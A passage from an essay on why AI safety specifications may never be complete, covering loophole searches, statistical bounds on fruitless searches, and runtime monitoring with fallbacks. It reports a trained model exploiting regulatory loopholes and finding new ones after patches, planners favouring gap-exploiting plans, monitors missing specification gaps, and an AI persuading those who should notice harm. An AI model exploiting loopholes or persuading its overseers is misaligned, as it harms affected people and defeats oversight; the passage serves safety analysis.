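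In a larger trial, described in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 32 real regulations as they stood before certain loopholes were closed. They trained a fairly small language model to get the best outcome in a simulation of each, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61% of the loopholes that were later closed. The model may have read about some of them in its earlier training, since they were public, but it still missed 39% of the loopholes that people had already found.

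Liu and colleagues also added a patch for each loophole the model found. They did this for 100 rounds on five of the regulations, and new loopholes kept appearing. Many patches changed the wording but left the underlying weakness, which later strategies exploited while complying with the new wording. If safety lists behave this way, adding a property for every known gap may never produce a complete list. A broad prohibition such as boundary preservation might have fewer loopholes than a detailed regulation, but nobody seems to have tested one this way.

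*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) also reports a successful search but notes that the result came from a finite sample of behaviour under one interpretation of the law.

Disagreement between AI models can reveal problems even when there is no correct answer to compare against. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 situations in which two values conflict and compared the responses of 12 models. All five OpenAI models failed a check against the company's published specification in 9.7% of sampled situations where they disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed little. Zhang and colleagues traced such failures to contradictions and unclear wording in the specification.

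This method can't detect a blind spot that all the models share. According to *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models often make related errors, so a majority vote can reinforce a mistake. The paper proposes having a model write the specification separately in two very different formal languages, and accepting it only if a solver proves the versions equivalent. This should catch many translation errors. But if the original request for the warehouse controller doesn't mention the worker's safety, both versions will probably omit it.

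### What a fruitless search shows

Suppose a search examines n scenarios and finds no gap. If the scenarios are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a fraction p of that distribution would reveal a gap, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A search of 300,000 scenarios that found nothing would therefore give an upper bound of 1 in 100,000. For a service with a billion conversations a week, that bound would still allow up to 10,000 failures a week. Researchers would need to sample about 156 trillion scenarios without finding a gap to show that such a service stays below the earlier limit of one catastrophe in 52 trillion conversations.

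The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every gap the search produces. If the judge notices only a fraction s of them, the bound becomes about 3/(sn). When Liu and colleagues asked models to criticise their own strategies, the models flagged only 37% of the loopholes. At that rate, finding no gaps in 300,000 scenarios would give a bound of about 1 in 37,000.

Real catastrophes don't come from a fixed distribution. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, a chatbot that gives advice about stress does well in a six-month trial and then spreads to more than half of people in their twenties. Groups of friends get the same advice and leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial hadn't recruited groups of friends, so recruiting more participants the same way wouldn't have revealed the problem.

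A capable planner compares plans and picks the one that scores best, rather than choosing at random. Suppose 1 in 100,000 permitted plans exploits a gap, and the planner compares ten million. About 100 of those plans will exploit a gap, and if doing so saves money or effort, one of them may well score best. Plans that exploit gaps can therefore be rare in a random sample but common among the plans a system chooses. A search that also optimises hard, as in the trial by Liu and colleagues, is a more realistic test, but the 3/n formula doesn't apply to it.

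Dietterich's objection applies here too, because a search can only find scenarios that its model can represent. If the model contains no crops, the search will never find a scenario in which disease destroys the world's wheat, however many it examines.

### Monitoring and fallback

Even if nobody can show that a list is complete, people can still try to notice its gaps in time. Ammann recommends a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to a backup controller if the two diverge. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. They had no proven limit on the approximation's error, but a monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as predicted.

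Such a monitor can find errors in the model but may miss gaps in the list. When the warehouse controller locks the doors, the temperature behaves as predicted, so the monitor doesn't intervene while the worker is trapped. People therefore also have to look for harms missing from the specification. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends detecting anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions a system was designed for, and argues that "Design is never finished". Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and approval to end immediately if it doesn't.

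Timing determines whether this can make up for a missing property. If people need time D to detect a harm and time R to respond, and the harm becomes irreversible after time H, they can prevent irreversible damage only if:

D + R < H

The trapped worker can bang on the door, and a colleague can open it within minutes. A disease with a long incubation period may spread around the world before anyone notices it. Persuasion can make D very long, because the AI has persuaded the people who should notice the problem.

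Generic properties can therefore be useful even if the list is incomplete. Reversibility and limits on side effects can increase H, and a time limit forces people to review the system regularly. These limits may slow down a harm that no property forbids, so that people have time to stop it. They help much less with sudden harms, such as a first strike with missiles.

A fallback also has to be safe, but shutting down may not be if people can no longer run essential services themselves. Somebody also has to keep paying for the monitoring. Dietterich, drawing on Leveson's work, thinks the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the organisations responsible for it. A long period without accidents makes such cuts easier to justify, even though it may only mean nobody has encountered the gap yet.
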